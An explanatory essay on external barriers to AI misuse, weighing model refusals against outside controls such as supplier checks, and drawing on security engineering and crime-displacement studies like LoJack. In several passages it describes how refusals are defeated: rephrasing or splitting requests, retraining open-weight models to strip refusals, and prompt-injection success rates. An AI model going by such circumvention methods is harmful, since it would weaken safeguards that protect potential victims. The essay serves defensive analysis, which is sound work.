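# External barriers to AI misuse: what stops a method of attack and what only moves it

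## What external controls are and what they must stop

External controls on AI misuse are obstacles outside an AI model that hinder a person who wants to do harm, whatever text the model produces. Examples include laboratory suppliers that check customers before shipping, logins that require a second proof of identity, and police units that trace fraudsters. Most of these controls predate AI chatbots, but they have drawn new interest because models trained to refuse harmful requests do not do so reliably.

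*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to write spear-phishing messages, which are fraudulent emails tailored to particular recipients. The criminal wants confidential files from an arms manufacturer to sell to a foreign state. A misuse route is the sequence of steps that turns such an intention into a particular harm. The table divides this route into five steps, with barriers taken from the paper.

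| Step | What the criminal must do | Where a refusal acts | Where outside barriers act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Decide that the theft is worth trying | Nowhere | A credible threat of punishment raises the expected cost |
| Knowledge | Produce a convincing message | The model declines to write it | Hardly anywhere |
| Access | Find the names and addresses of staff | Only if the criminal asks the model to find them | The company makes staff contact details hard to get |
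| Execution | Trick an employee into giving a way in | Nowhere | Staff training, warnings on suspect emails, a rule that sensitive files need a colleague's approval |
| Harm | Take the files and sell them | Nowhere | False documents among the real ones; measures that discourage experts from working for the buyer |

The refusal applies in one row and part of another. If the criminal hands the whole job to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks of many steps with little supervision, its refusal training could apply in the execution row too. Outside barriers cover four of the rows but almost none of the knowledge row, since nobody controls access to ways of phrasing an email. Other routes require physical materials instead of contact details. Someone who wants a biological weapon, for example, has to obtain genetic material and equipment, and each seller can run a check.

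### The terms

A *refusal* is a model's trained behaviour of declining a harmful request, such as a criminal's request for an email that impersonates the firm's IT department. An *external control*, or barrier, is an obstacle on a misuse route that works whether or not an AI model refuses to help. The approval rule on sensitive files is an external control because it hinders the criminal equally, whoever wrote the email. An AI company can also run external controls, such as checking a customer's identity before opening an account. That check works regardless of what the model has learned to decline.

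An *attack mode* is a method of attack, such as account takeover, and a *target* is the person, place or system attacked, such as one hospital's payroll system. A barrier can make one target safe while attackers keep using the mode elsewhere. *Displacement* occurs when a blocked attacker moves to another target, place, time or method, as when the hospital adds a second login step and the thief tries the hospital in the next town.

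An *informational capability* consists of knowledge, designs or code that people can copy at almost no cost. This includes a program that exploits a software flaw, but not a technician's manual skill. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes the same distinction in discussing robots, where a model's capabilities stop being "merely informational" once it controls a machine that moves.

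### Deny, delay, detect, deter

Physical security has standard terms for what a barrier does, and they apply with little change to laboratories and computer networks.

To *deny* is to withhold something the attacker needs for the next step. A simple example is a guarded door, and *Securing Facilities*, from the Jewish community organisation Jewish Heart NJ in New Jersey, uses the word in this sense. *Beyond the Perimeter* (2021), from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises on protecting sensitive sites, uses the word more broadly. It recommends denying adversaries the information and other resources they need for planning. Online, a second login step denies account access to someone who has only the password.

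To *delay* is to make a step take longer. Delay has little value alone. A safe that takes an hour to open doesn't protect its contents in an office that stands empty all weekend. NPSA therefore counts useful delay from the moment somebody detects the attack. The *Security Standard* (2022) of the British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which covers DWP's own premises, describes delay more ambitiously, as preventing the attack from reaching the asset. That is denial, and most walls can't achieve it unless somebody responds to the attack.

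To *detect* an attack is to establish that it is under way and set off the response. The DWP standard requires entrance doors to show evidence of a break-in or an attempted one, so that a guard learns of the attempt even if the lock held.

To *deter* is to influence an attacker's decision before an attack. Bernardi and colleagues borrow a distinction from military strategy between deterrence by denial, which makes an attempt likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment, which makes capture and punishment likely. They add that a prison sentence has its main effect before the harm, on people still deciding whether to attack, although it looks like a measure that comes afterward.

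One measure can serve several of these purposes in turn. NPSA advises owners to limit what outsiders can read about a site. A would-be attacker then has to visit, perhaps more than once, which lengthens the planning and gives guards a chance to detect them, for instance by asking "can I help you?" The advice assumes that the missing facts are available only at the site. If the attacker can get the facts from a file that somebody has already copied, a visit is unnecessary, and the measure adds no delay or chance of detection.

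### Why barriers should not depend on refusals

Refusals can fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific assessment prepared with help from more than 100 experts, finds that it has become harder to extract harmful output from models. Users still sometimes manage it by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller ones.

Better training might fix that, but not the problem that the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor consider more fundamental in *AI safety is not a model property*. A persuasive email can serve a marketing campaign or a phishing campaign, and the request for it may be worded identically in both cases. A model that writes the email for a phisher has then broken no rule, and the text gave it no grounds to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must lie primarily outside models, at the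 places where attackers use the output.

A published reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that this claim is too sweeping. Some interventions make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, so blanket statements either way do not help. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor do not call the training of models useless. Whether it makes sense to intervene at the level of the model depends largely on how much a request reveals about its purpose. Refusing a request for help making a pathogen more dangerous affects few honest users, but nothing in a request for a friendly email to an accounts department shows whether it will be used for harm.

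Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, weaken refusals in another way. Anyone who has the parameters can retrain the model until it no longer refuses, and the developer cannot recall a release, as Bengio and colleagues stress in the Safety Report. Hosting sites can take a model down, which puts off casual users, but a determined person can keep a copy or find one elsewhere. Parameters that are not released publicly can still leak. Bernardi and colleagues recall that Meta's Llama leaked onto the internet a week after the company had offered it to researchers on request. A policy essay on the blog Educated Guesswork argues that guardrails on hosted models are modestly effective, but that sophisticated users can switch to open models.

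Some evidence argues against giving up on open models altogether. According to the Safety Report, removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times more effective against malicious retraining than defences that developers add afterwards, though it may also weaken the model's useful abilities.

A model's abilities at release are also a poor guide to what people will do with it later. Goemans and colleagues list ways to strengthen a finished model without training a new one: letting it compute for longer on each problem, building software around it that supplies tools and divides up the work, or combining it with restricted data. A developer testing before release cannot foresee all of these. Goemans and colleagues also consider the objection that the most striking results of this kind have relied on models at or near the frontier, so the model remains the main place to intervene.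 They respond that the strongest results may well continue to depend on those models while weaker models can be made to do more, which would let more people do something dangerous.

Perhaps the best argument for external barriers is that they also apply to attackers who use no AI. If models turn out to add little to what a poisoner or a thief could already do, a supplier's check still stops ordinary poisoners, so its value doesn't depend on forecasting AI correctly. Barriers later in the route to an attack can also spare legitimate work. Bernardi and colleagues point out that removing virology from a model may hinder bioterrorists, but also students and scientists who fight disease. A check on who orders dangerous material doesn't restrict students' questions, though it shifts the burden to honest laboratories that order the material.

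### Societal adaptation and resilience

Bernardi and colleagues generalize these ideas by describing a five-step causal chain: somebody develops an AI capability, it diffuses to users, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider impact. Measures that act before development or diffusion, such as training a model to refuse or limiting who can use it, are "capability-modifying". Later measures are *adaptation*, which they define as reducing the expected negative impacts from a given level of diffusion of a given capability. The distinction parallels the one in climate policy between mitigation, which cuts emissions, and adaptation, which prepares for the warming that comes regardless.

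Adaptation takes three forms, each acting at a different stage. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, defence keeps that use from causing its initial harm, and remedy limits the impact afterwards. For an attack on a power grid, avoidance could mean international agreements to prosecute attackers, defence could mean using AI to find and patch software flaws before attackers can exploit them, and remedy could mean backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid. Backup power does not hinder an attack, but it counts as adaptation because it reduces the harm.

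The boundary that Bernardi and colleagues draw differs slightly from the one between refusals and external controls. They count an AI company's closing of an abusive customer's account as capability-modifying because it changes who has access, even though it doesn't involve a refusal. They make no claims about the merits of the measures they list, so their framework can help identify candidate barriers but can't be used to determine which ones work.

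The paper's case for adaptation rests partly on the falling cost of training. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more groups can afford to train a model with a given capability, supervising all of them becomes impractical and, in the paper's view, undesirable.

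Two international documents from 2026 discuss this theme as societal resilience. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" for a society's capacity to adapt by identifying risks, choosing responses and measuring whether they worked. The Safety Report uses it for how well a society's systems can resist a shock, absorb it, recover afterwards and adapt before the next one. Most of the barriers discussed here belong under resistance, where the report's examples include screening DNA orders and the customers who place them, and multi-factor authentication. Isolating infected parts of a network counts as absorption, and restoring data from offline backups counts as recovery. The report presents all these measures as a further layer beside technical safeguards, because the safeguards will probably fail to prevent some incidents.

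The other document is the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a meeting of more than 100 participants in May. It makes societal resilience a fourth pillar of safety research, alongside the three in the 2025 edition: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them after deployment. The change was made because growing numbers of incidents show that prevention alone is insufficient, especially for models with public weights. The priorities under the new pillar include defences along the supply chains for biological and chemical threats and faster repair of software flaws. They reflect a judgement about where research should go and are not evidence that the barriers work.

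The Safety Report describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Response plans for computer intrusions are relatively mature, while algorithms that detect AI-generated content are at an early stage. For most measures, there is little concrete evidence of how well they work against AI-related harm. The report's examples come from precedents that did not involve AI. They should be treated with caution because the attackers had no AI model to consult when a barrier stopped them, but not dismissed, since some have long records.

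Funding is also short. The UK AI Security Institute has awarded grants totaling up to £4 million for safeguarding societal systems, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but technical work on resilience is only one of the causes the pledge covers. The Safety Report suggests that resilience is underfunded because its benefits spread across society, so each company or agency has reason to spend too little on it.

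### Two questions for any barrier

NPSA's *Protecting Your Assets* (2023) defines the aim of deterrence as to "stop or displace the attack". The two outcomes are equally good for a building's owner, but displacement can send the attacker to the neighbours. The causal chain of Bernardi and colleagues also misses displacement, because it follows one harmful use at a time and leaves out a criminal who abandons that use for another. A company that sees phishing against its own staff fall to zero cannot tell from that figure alone whether there is less phishing overall. The question for any barrier is whether it ends the attack mode or moves the attacker to another target or method.

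The other question, raised by the nearly empty cell in the table, is whether the barrier holds when the capability the attacker has gained is information. A supplier can refuse to ship a substance and a guard can refuse entry, but no one can take back a design that thousands of people have already copied. If an attack still requires materials, barriers at the later steps may hold even after the knowledge has spread. How well they hold is uncertain. For biological and chemical weapons, the Safety Report finds it difficult to assess how far material obstacles still constrain those who seek them. If an attack is digital throughout, the only remaining barriers may be the defences of each account and system under attack.

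## How several barriers on one route add up

Suppose the criminal in the phishing example must get past three barriers to steal the arms manufacturer's files: automatic warnings on suspect emails, staff training, and a rule that a colleague must approve access to sensitive files. Suppose also that each barrier stops 80% of attackers. The share who get past all three depends on whether the same attackers tend to beat every barrier.

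### The product rule

If getting past one barrier makes an attacker neither more nor less likely to get past the next, the barriers are *independent*. The chance of passing all of them is then the product of the chances of passing each:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

Three barriers let only 0.8% of attackers through, and a fourth of the same quality would cut that to 0.16%. Layered defences are appealing because several mediocre barriers together can work as well as a strong one. This calculation covers only barriers that the attacker cannot avoid. A thief who takes a laptop from a parked car never encounters the email warnings, so the calculation changes when attackers can choose among several routes.

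Treating barriers as independent is a strong assumption. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) give the example of two programs that each fail once in a thousand demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million demands. Littlewood and Strigini consider such claims of independence hard to justify and "rarely (if ever) correct".

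### Shared failure

Suppose that 5% of attackers have an accomplice on the manufacturer's staff, who opens the email, ignores the warning and signs the approval. The accomplice defeats all three barriers at once. Each barrier still stops 80% of attackers overall, so its own record looks the same as before. The new total takes four steps:

1. Each barrier lets 20% of all attackers through. Those with an accomplice make up 5 of these 20 percentage points.
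2. The other 15 points come from the 95% who have no accomplice, so each of them passes a given barrier with a chance of 0.15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8%.
3. If the barriers are independent for this group, the chance of passing all three is 0.158 × 0.158 × 0.158, or about 0.39%. This adds 0.95 × 0.39%, or about 0.37% of all attackers.
4. Adding the 5% who always pass gives about 5.4%.

That is roughly seven times the 0.8% that the product rule predicts, and more than nine in ten of those who succeed have an accomplice. A fourth barrier that the accomplice can also defeat barely helps, because the total cannot fall below 5%. If the fourth barrier is instead an outside firm that monitors data leaving the network and stops 80% of thefts, with or without an accomplice, the total drops to about 1.1%. Testing the barriers one at a time would not reveal the shared weakness, because each would stop 80%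 of thefts whether or not an accomplice could defeat them all.

### Repeated tries

These figures assume that each attacker tries once. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try has a 0.8% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. The formula assumes that tries are free, which is nearly true of digital attacks. A failed phishing email costs almost nothing, and the sender can immediately write another or use software to send thousands. Littlewood and Strigini add that attackers can run large attacks on computing resources stolen from around the internet, which makes it much cheaper to attack many targets at once.

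In prompt injection, an attacker gives an AI model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, cites developers' own reports that attackers given ten attempts succeeded about half the time against major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. If those attempts had been independent, each would have had about a 7% chance of success.

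The tries probably weren't independent, because attackers learn from failures. An attacker who learns does better than the formula predicts, while one who keeps failing for the same reason does worse. In the example with the accomplice, 5% of attackers succeed on the first try, and each of the others has a 0.39% chance per try. After 100 tries, about 36% of all attackers have succeeded, compared with 55% if the barriers were fully independent. Shared failure hurts the defender most when attackers get only a few tries, and in this example the disadvantage disappears after about a dozen.

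The calculation changes again if a barrier records failures and somebody acts on the record. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 10% chance that the police identify and stop the attacker. Every attempt then ends in success (0.8%), capture (10% of the remaining 99.2%, or 9.92%) or another attempt. The chance of ever succeeding is at most 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 9.92), or about 7.5%, however many attempts the attacker planned. A barrier that blocks attempts without recording them leaves the chance at 55%. A refusal is like this if the user can rephrase the request and the company doesn't count refusals against the account.

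### The Swiss cheese model

Safety specialists often picture a row of barriers as slices of Swiss cheese. The picture comes from the British psychologist James Reason, who studied how accidents happen in complex organisations. According to Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, it began in a pub in 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air-safety investigation bureau, suggested the comparison with cheese in the early 1990s.

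The version that became famous, *Human error* (Reason, 2000), appeared in a medical journal. In it, every defence has holes that keep opening, closing and moving, and harm usually follows only when the holes in many layers "momentarily line up". Some holes are active failures, such as a nurse's slip or an operator switching off a safety system. Others come from latent conditions, weaknesses that designers and managers have built in and that may lie dormant for years. Understaffing, one of Reason's examples, could open holes in several layers at once.

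In the key update, Bengio and colleagues use a "Swiss cheese diagram" to show how AI protections can be layered. The four layers are the training of the model, safeguards added at deployment such as filters, monitoring after release, and societal resilience, which includes most external barriers. They describe all current techniques as flawed but say that layering them can offer much stronger protection. They also warn that sophisticated attacks designed to break each layer can defeat even several layers together.

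The main objection to the Swiss cheese picture is that it encourages people to multiply the barriers' failure probabilities together. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, complained that it assumes the barriers are independent and that whether the holes line up is partly random. Larouzee and Le Coze defend Reason by pointing out that his critics concentrate on his simplified drawing of 2000. One of his 1993 drawings shows a shared cause of failure, with a separate path for management decisions that directly weaken the barriers. Reason also said he never intended the picture as a scientific model that an experiment could refute. It seems fair to keep it as a reminder that every barrier has gaps, and to ask for other evidence before using it to estimate how many attackers get through.

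Leveson's objection is stronger for misuse than for accidents, because an attacker looks for a path through the holes and nobody in a hospital does. Littlewood and Strigini note that once intruders discover a security hole, they may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it. The same lined-up holes that would have caused one accident can then allow many attacks.

### Why separately built safeguards miss the same cases

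Having separate teams build the safeguards is an obvious remedy, but the safeguards may still fail together. Software engineers tested this idea in the 1980s, hoping that programs written separately would fail on different inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the results. In the best-known experiment, Leveson and her colleague John Knight ran 27 separately developed versions of a program on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

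The extra versions still helped. On average, systems that combined three versions and needed two of them to be right were about ten times as reliable as single versions. But the results varied widely, and some of these systems were less reliable than some single versions.

The explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended an earlier model by Eckhardt and Lee that starts from this idea. Define the difficulty θ of an input as the chance that a program written for the task will fail on it. Two separately written programs both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all the inputs that turn up in use, this becomes

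chance that both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what the product rule gives. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So in practice, two programs written in the same way fail together more often than the product rule predicts, even if the teams never communicate.

Littlewood and colleagues give a simple example with five possible inputs. One makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure, while the other four are rare and cause failures with probabilities between 10% and 70%. A single program fails 0.58% of the time. If two programs failed independently, the chance of both failing would be about 0.0034%, but it is actually 0.37%, about 110 times as high. When one program fails, the input is almost certainly a hard one, so the other program also fails about 64% of the time.

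An innocent-looking request for a friendly email to an accounts department is hard for phishing safeguards to catch. Two companies could train filters on separate data with separate staff, and both would let the request through.

Littlewood and Miller's contribution was to let the two programs come from different methods, so that an input can be hard for one and easy for the other. Littlewood and Strigini apply the result to two systems, A and B, that detect intrusions into a network:

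chance that both miss an attack = (A's miss rate × B's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive if A tends to miss the same attacks as B, and zero if their weaknesses are unrelated. It can also be negative, and then the pair misses fewer attacks than independent detectors would. Littlewood and Miller showed that this is possible in theory, but Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming it in a real application.

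The two best detectors therefore do not necessarily make the best pair. A weaker detector may add more if it catches attacks that the stronger one misses. To tell whether it does, a buyer needs each detector's miss rate for each type of attack, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the few published tests often gave only averages.

### A test of independence

Whether two barriers fail together also depends on the threat. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the 13 root servers of the internet's naming system, which are spread around the world so that one bomb or flood would not disable them all. Physically attacking all of them takes close to 13 times the effort of attacking one. But if all 13 run software with the same defect, an attacker who finds it can enter every server with little extra work.

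Defenders rarely have the data to calculate a covariance, but they can check for the most likely causes of shared failure. Two barriers are more likely to fail separately if different organisations operate them, they rely on different evidence, and defeating each takes a different skill. The table applies this test to two pairs of safeguards.

| | Refusal and a filter from the same company | Refusal and a supplier's check |
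|---|---|---|
| Operator | One company | An AI company and a seller of materials |
| Evidence | Mostly the same conversation | The wording of a request; the buyer's identity and stated purpose |
| Skill needed to defeat it | Disguising a request in words, for both | Disguising a request in words; passing as a legitimate customer |

The refusal and the filter do badly on all three counts. One management decision can weaken both, and wording that hides the purpose of a request may defeat both. A filter that checks the model's answer may still catch some requests that the refusal misses, because a disguised question can produce a recognisable answer. But because the two barriers can fail together, their failure rates should not simply be multiplied.

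The supplier's check does much better. Clever wording may get a recipe out of a model, but it doesn't give the user a laboratory address or a purchasing history. If somebody releases the model's parameters and users remove its refusals, the supplier can still check customers.

Even these two barriers are not fully independent, because an expert at a real laboratory may find both easy to pass. A model that no longer refuses might also help a buyer write a plausible statement of purpose, so suppliers have a reason to verify such statements with someone other than the buyer.

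Defenders can make a more modest claim without assuming independence. Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning implies that, for each type of attacker who must pass both barriers, the pair lets through no more than the better barrier against that type would alone. Suppose half of attackers are novices and half are experts. The refusal lets through 10% of novices and 80% of experts, while the supplier's check lets through 50% of novices and 30% of experts. Alone, the refusal lets through 45% of all attackers and the check lets through 40%. Together they let through at most 10% of novices and 30% of experts, or 20% of all attackers, even if their failures overlap as much as possible within each group.

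## When a barrier prevents attacks and when it only moves them

Even a barrier that nobody gets past may prevent little harm if attackers can choose among other routes. How much harm it prevents depends on what else they could do.

### The attacker's choice

A simple model assumes that an attacker takes the route with the highest expected return, unless something lawful pays better. The expected return is the gain, adjusted for the chance of failure, minus the cost of the attempt and the risk of punishment. Suppose a fraudster has two routes, with expected returns of 10 and 7, and could earn 2 from honest work.

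With no barriers, the fraudster takes the route worth 10. Blocking that route leaves the one worth 7, so the fraudster loses 3 and the attacks continue. Blocking both routes leaves only honest work, so the fraudster loses 8 in total and the attacks end. Blocking only the route worth 7 achieves nothing, because the fraudster wasn't using it. A barrier can therefore look useless when tested alone, yet end the attacks once another barrier is in place.

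Many barriers make a route worse without closing it. If a barrier lowers the value of the fraudster's better route from 10 to 8, the fraudster earns less but keeps using it, because the other route is worth only 7. If the barrier lowers the value to 6, the fraudster switches to the other route.

The same barrier can prevent some attacks and move others, because attackers also differ in what else they could do. Suppose the value of honest work to a group of fraudsters is spread evenly from 0 to 10. Blocking the better route makes 30% of them quit, because honest work is worth more to them than the 7 they would get from the other route. The remaining 70% switch routes.

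An attacker's gain from a method is a poor guide to the harm it does to victims. A barrier that makes fraudsters switch methods has helped if they then do half as much damage as before, but it may have made matters worse if they do twice as much. Criminologists call these outcomes benign and malign displacement. *Defining Displacement*, part of an American guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, includes a move from robbery to petty theft among its examples of benign displacement.

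### Changes of target and changes of method

The guide counts a switch to another type of crime as displacement, along with changes of target, place, time and method. Some criminologists also include cases in which new offenders replace those who have quit or gone to prison. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls this replacement, because nobody has changed their behaviour to get around a barrier. But the victims are no better off, and arrests alone may achieve little where an opportunity is attractive enough to draw in new offenders.

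The most useful distinction for judging a barrier is whether it leads attackers to change their target or their method. When the hospital in the earlier example adds a second login step to its payroll system, a thief might move on to another hospital. That thief is still using stolen passwords, and would have to stop if every hospital added the step. Another thief might instead persuade a payroll clerk to redirect the salaries. More login steps won't help against this method, which calls for a different barrier, such as a rule that clerks phone employees before changing their bank details.

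Moving to another place or time usually leaves the method unchanged, so wider coverage can deal with those moves too.

### Visible and hidden protection

A thief who can see which targets are protected can choose one that isn't. If the protection is hidden, every target carries some risk. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, writes the decision of a car thief as an inequality. The thief steals a car if

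B × (1 − P) − J × P ≥ C

where B is the payment for the stolen car, P the chance of failing and going to jail, J the loss from jail, and C the cost of the theft in time and tools.

Suppose that B is 12, C is 2 and J is 38, and that the thief fails only when a car carries a hidden tracking device, but then always fails. P is then the share of cars with a tracker, and the thief's expected return is

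12 × (1 − P) − 38 × P − 2 = 10 − 50 × P

With no trackers, theft is worth 10, the same as the fraudster's better route. Above 6% coverage, theft is worth less to the thief than an alternative worth 7. Above 16%, it is also worth less than honest work, which is worth 2.

Visible trackers need far more coverage, because the thief only has to find a car without one. If checking a car reduces the thief's payoff by 0.1 and a share u of cars is unprotected, the search takes 1/u checks on average, and theft is worth 10 − 0.1/u. At 90% coverage, the thief checks about ten cars and still gets 9. The alternative worth 7 becomes better than theft only when coverage passes about 97%, and honest work only near 99%.

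Hidden protection has this advantage because a thief who steals a protected car by mistake risks a heavy penalty. If a tracker led the police to the car but never to the thief, J would be zero, and coverage would have to exceed 67% for honest work to pay better than theft.

### The LoJack studies

The best evidence on visible and hidden protection comes from LoJack, a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car. When the owner reports a theft, the company or the police activate the transmitter remotely and follow its signal. In the United States any car owner could buy LoJack, and no sticker showed which cars had it. LoJack started in Massachusetts in 1986 and served 12 markets by the end of 1994.

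Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, examined how car theft changed where LoJack, a hidden tracking device, became available. Thieves can't tell which cars have the device, so owners who never bought one also benefit from any fall in theft. This is a diffusion of benefits, the opposite of displacement. They found that theft fell sharply in central cities and less in the rest of the state, while rates of other crimes hardly changed. In the central cities, every three devices prevented about one theft a year.

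*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the study, reports that car theft had fallen by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area since LoJack arrived. These are simple comparisons over time, so they include the effects of anything else that changed in those cities.

The effect is surprisingly large for such low coverage. Fewer than 2% of cars carried the device, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay by the think tank Institute for Progress that uses LoJack as an analogy. In the example above, 2% coverage lowers the thief's return only from 10 to 9, which would deter few thieves.

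Repetition probably explains part of the gap. If a chop shop, where criminals take stolen cars apart to sell the pieces, takes in 50 cars a year and each has a 2% chance of having a tracker, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Thieves who took a LoJack car were also three times as likely to be arrested, and the device led to the break-up of 53 chop shops in Los Angeles alone, as NBER reports. Some of the fall in theft may therefore have come from removing criminals rather than deterring them.

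In Mexico, the same device was much easier for thieves to avoid. Ford installed it free in selected new models sold in four states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. In *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) used insurers' records of thefts from 1999 to 2004, broken down by state, model and year of sale. He compared thefts in each group of cars with the same group's earlier level and allowed for trends within each state. A comparison with other states would have exaggerated the device's effect, because thieves who moved there would have raised thefts in those states.

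| Group of cars | Thefts a year before LoJack | Estimated change in thefts a year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoJack-equipped models, LoJack states | 247 | −119 | 2 |
| Other models, LoJack states | 3,873 | −298 | 236 |
| Same Ford models, other states | 42 | +22 | 5 |
| Other models, other states | 824 | +42 | 49 |

Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%. Insurers recorded a theft even if the police later recovered the car, so the fall reflects fewer attempts rather than better recovery. But thefts of the same Ford models in other states rose by 52%. These 22 extra thefts equal 18% of the 119 prevented. The increase was greatest in the nearest third of states, where the theft risk for these models rose by 156%.

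Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear shift to other models. His explanation is that many thieves were supplying parts for particular models, so the closest substitute for a protected Ford was the same model in the next state rather than a different minivan on the same street.

Thefts of other models in the LoJack states fell by an estimated 298, but the standard error in the table shows that this estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise of 119. Every prevented theft could have been replaced by the theft of another model nearby without the study clearly detecting it. The 18% figure covers only the displacement that the study could detect, and it also depends on the analysis. In the 2008 version of the paper, Gonzalez-Navarro concluded that thefts in neighbouring states replaced most of the thefts prevented.

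Uncertainty can deter thieves even within a group of cars they recognise, as the Mexican programme shows. After a year, owners had to pay about $100 to keep the tracking service, and only 60% did. The theft risk of these car models was 51% lower in the first year and still 44% lower in the second. Thieves could not tell who had paid, so owners who did not pay kept most of the protection. Gonzalez-Navarro notes that thieves may simply not have known that renewal was optional.

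The two programmes also gave people different incentives to buy. American owners received less than a tenth of the total benefit of their devices, according to Ayres and Levitt, so too few people bought them. Visible protection is easier to sell because more of the benefit goes to the buyer, but some of that benefit comes from shifting crime to the neighbours.

### Measuring how much has moved

Police forces rarely know where a particular offender went after meeting a barrier. Evaluators therefore compare crime counts in the area that received the barrier, a neighbouring area where offenders might go, and a control area that shows the general trend. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, combined these counts in the weighted displacement quotient:

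(change in neighbouring area ÷ control area) ÷ (change in target area ÷ control area)

Each change is the ratio after the barrier minus the ratio before it. Suppose crimes in the target area fall from 100 to 60, crimes in the neighbouring area rise from 50 to 58, and the control area stays at 1,000.

1. The neighbouring area's ratio rises from 0.050 to 0.058, a change of +0.008.
2. The target area's ratio falls from 0.100 to 0.060, a change of −0.040.
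3. The quotient is 0.008 ÷ −0.040 = −0.2.

Displacement to the neighbouring area has offset a fifth of the gain. A quotient below −1 would mean that displacement outweighed the gain, and a positive quotient would mean that the neighbouring area benefited too. This applies only if crime in the target area fell relative to the control area, since otherwise there is no gain to offset.

The quotient is a proportion. To get the number of crimes prevented, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* adds the differences between the expected and actual counts in both areas. Here, 40 crimes prevented in the target area minus 8 extra crimes next door leaves a net 32 prevented.

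Both results depend heavily on how crime changes in the control area. If crime there had fallen from 1,000 to 900, evaluators would have expected 90 crimes in the target area and 45 next door without the barrier. The target area would then have only 30 fewer crimes than expected and the neighbouring area 13 more. The quotient would be −0.43, and the number of crimes prevented would fall from 32 to 17.

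Small counts also fluctuate by chance. If crimes occur independently at a steady rate, the difference between two counts of around 50 has a standard deviation of about 10, so the rise of 8 in the example could be due to chance. The quotient doesn't show this uncertainty. The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe asked for a way to put confidence intervals around it. Wheeler (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, replied that this was impossible and proposed a statistic based on differences, which does allow them.

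### What reviews of crime prevention found

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) used 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention to test whether blocking a crime in one place just moves it elsewhere, as many people assume. Situational crime prevention tries to make particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding instead of reforming offenders. Many of the evaluations looked for more than one kind of displacement. The table gives the results as they appear in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*.

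| What might have changed | Times examined | Signs of displacement | Signs of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of crime | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Displacement is not inevitable. In the thirteen evaluations with enough data to compare the two, displacement was smaller on average than the gain.

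Diffusion is more common than displacement only for changes of place, which make up almost half of the examinations. In the other 300, evaluators saw displacement 28% of the time and diffusion 17%. The usual summary, that the two are equally common, leaves out this difference. The other kinds of change matter more for online misuse, where distance hardly limits an attacker, but there is less evidence about them. Evaluators looked for a change of method only 49 times.

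Random fluctuations in crime in neighbouring areas would also produce a roughly even split, and the review's method doesn't rule this out. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, the review's coders recorded whatever was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and many of the evaluations had designs too weak to support a confident conclusion. The Center recommends treating the percentages as a general guide.

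Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) also concluded, in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, that when police concentrate on particular areas, crime is more likely to fall in nearby areas (diffusion) than to move there (displacement). An evaluation of New Deal for Communities, a British programme for poor neighbourhoods, covered 383 surrounding zones. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, it found diffusion in 23% of them, displacement in 2% and neither in the rest.

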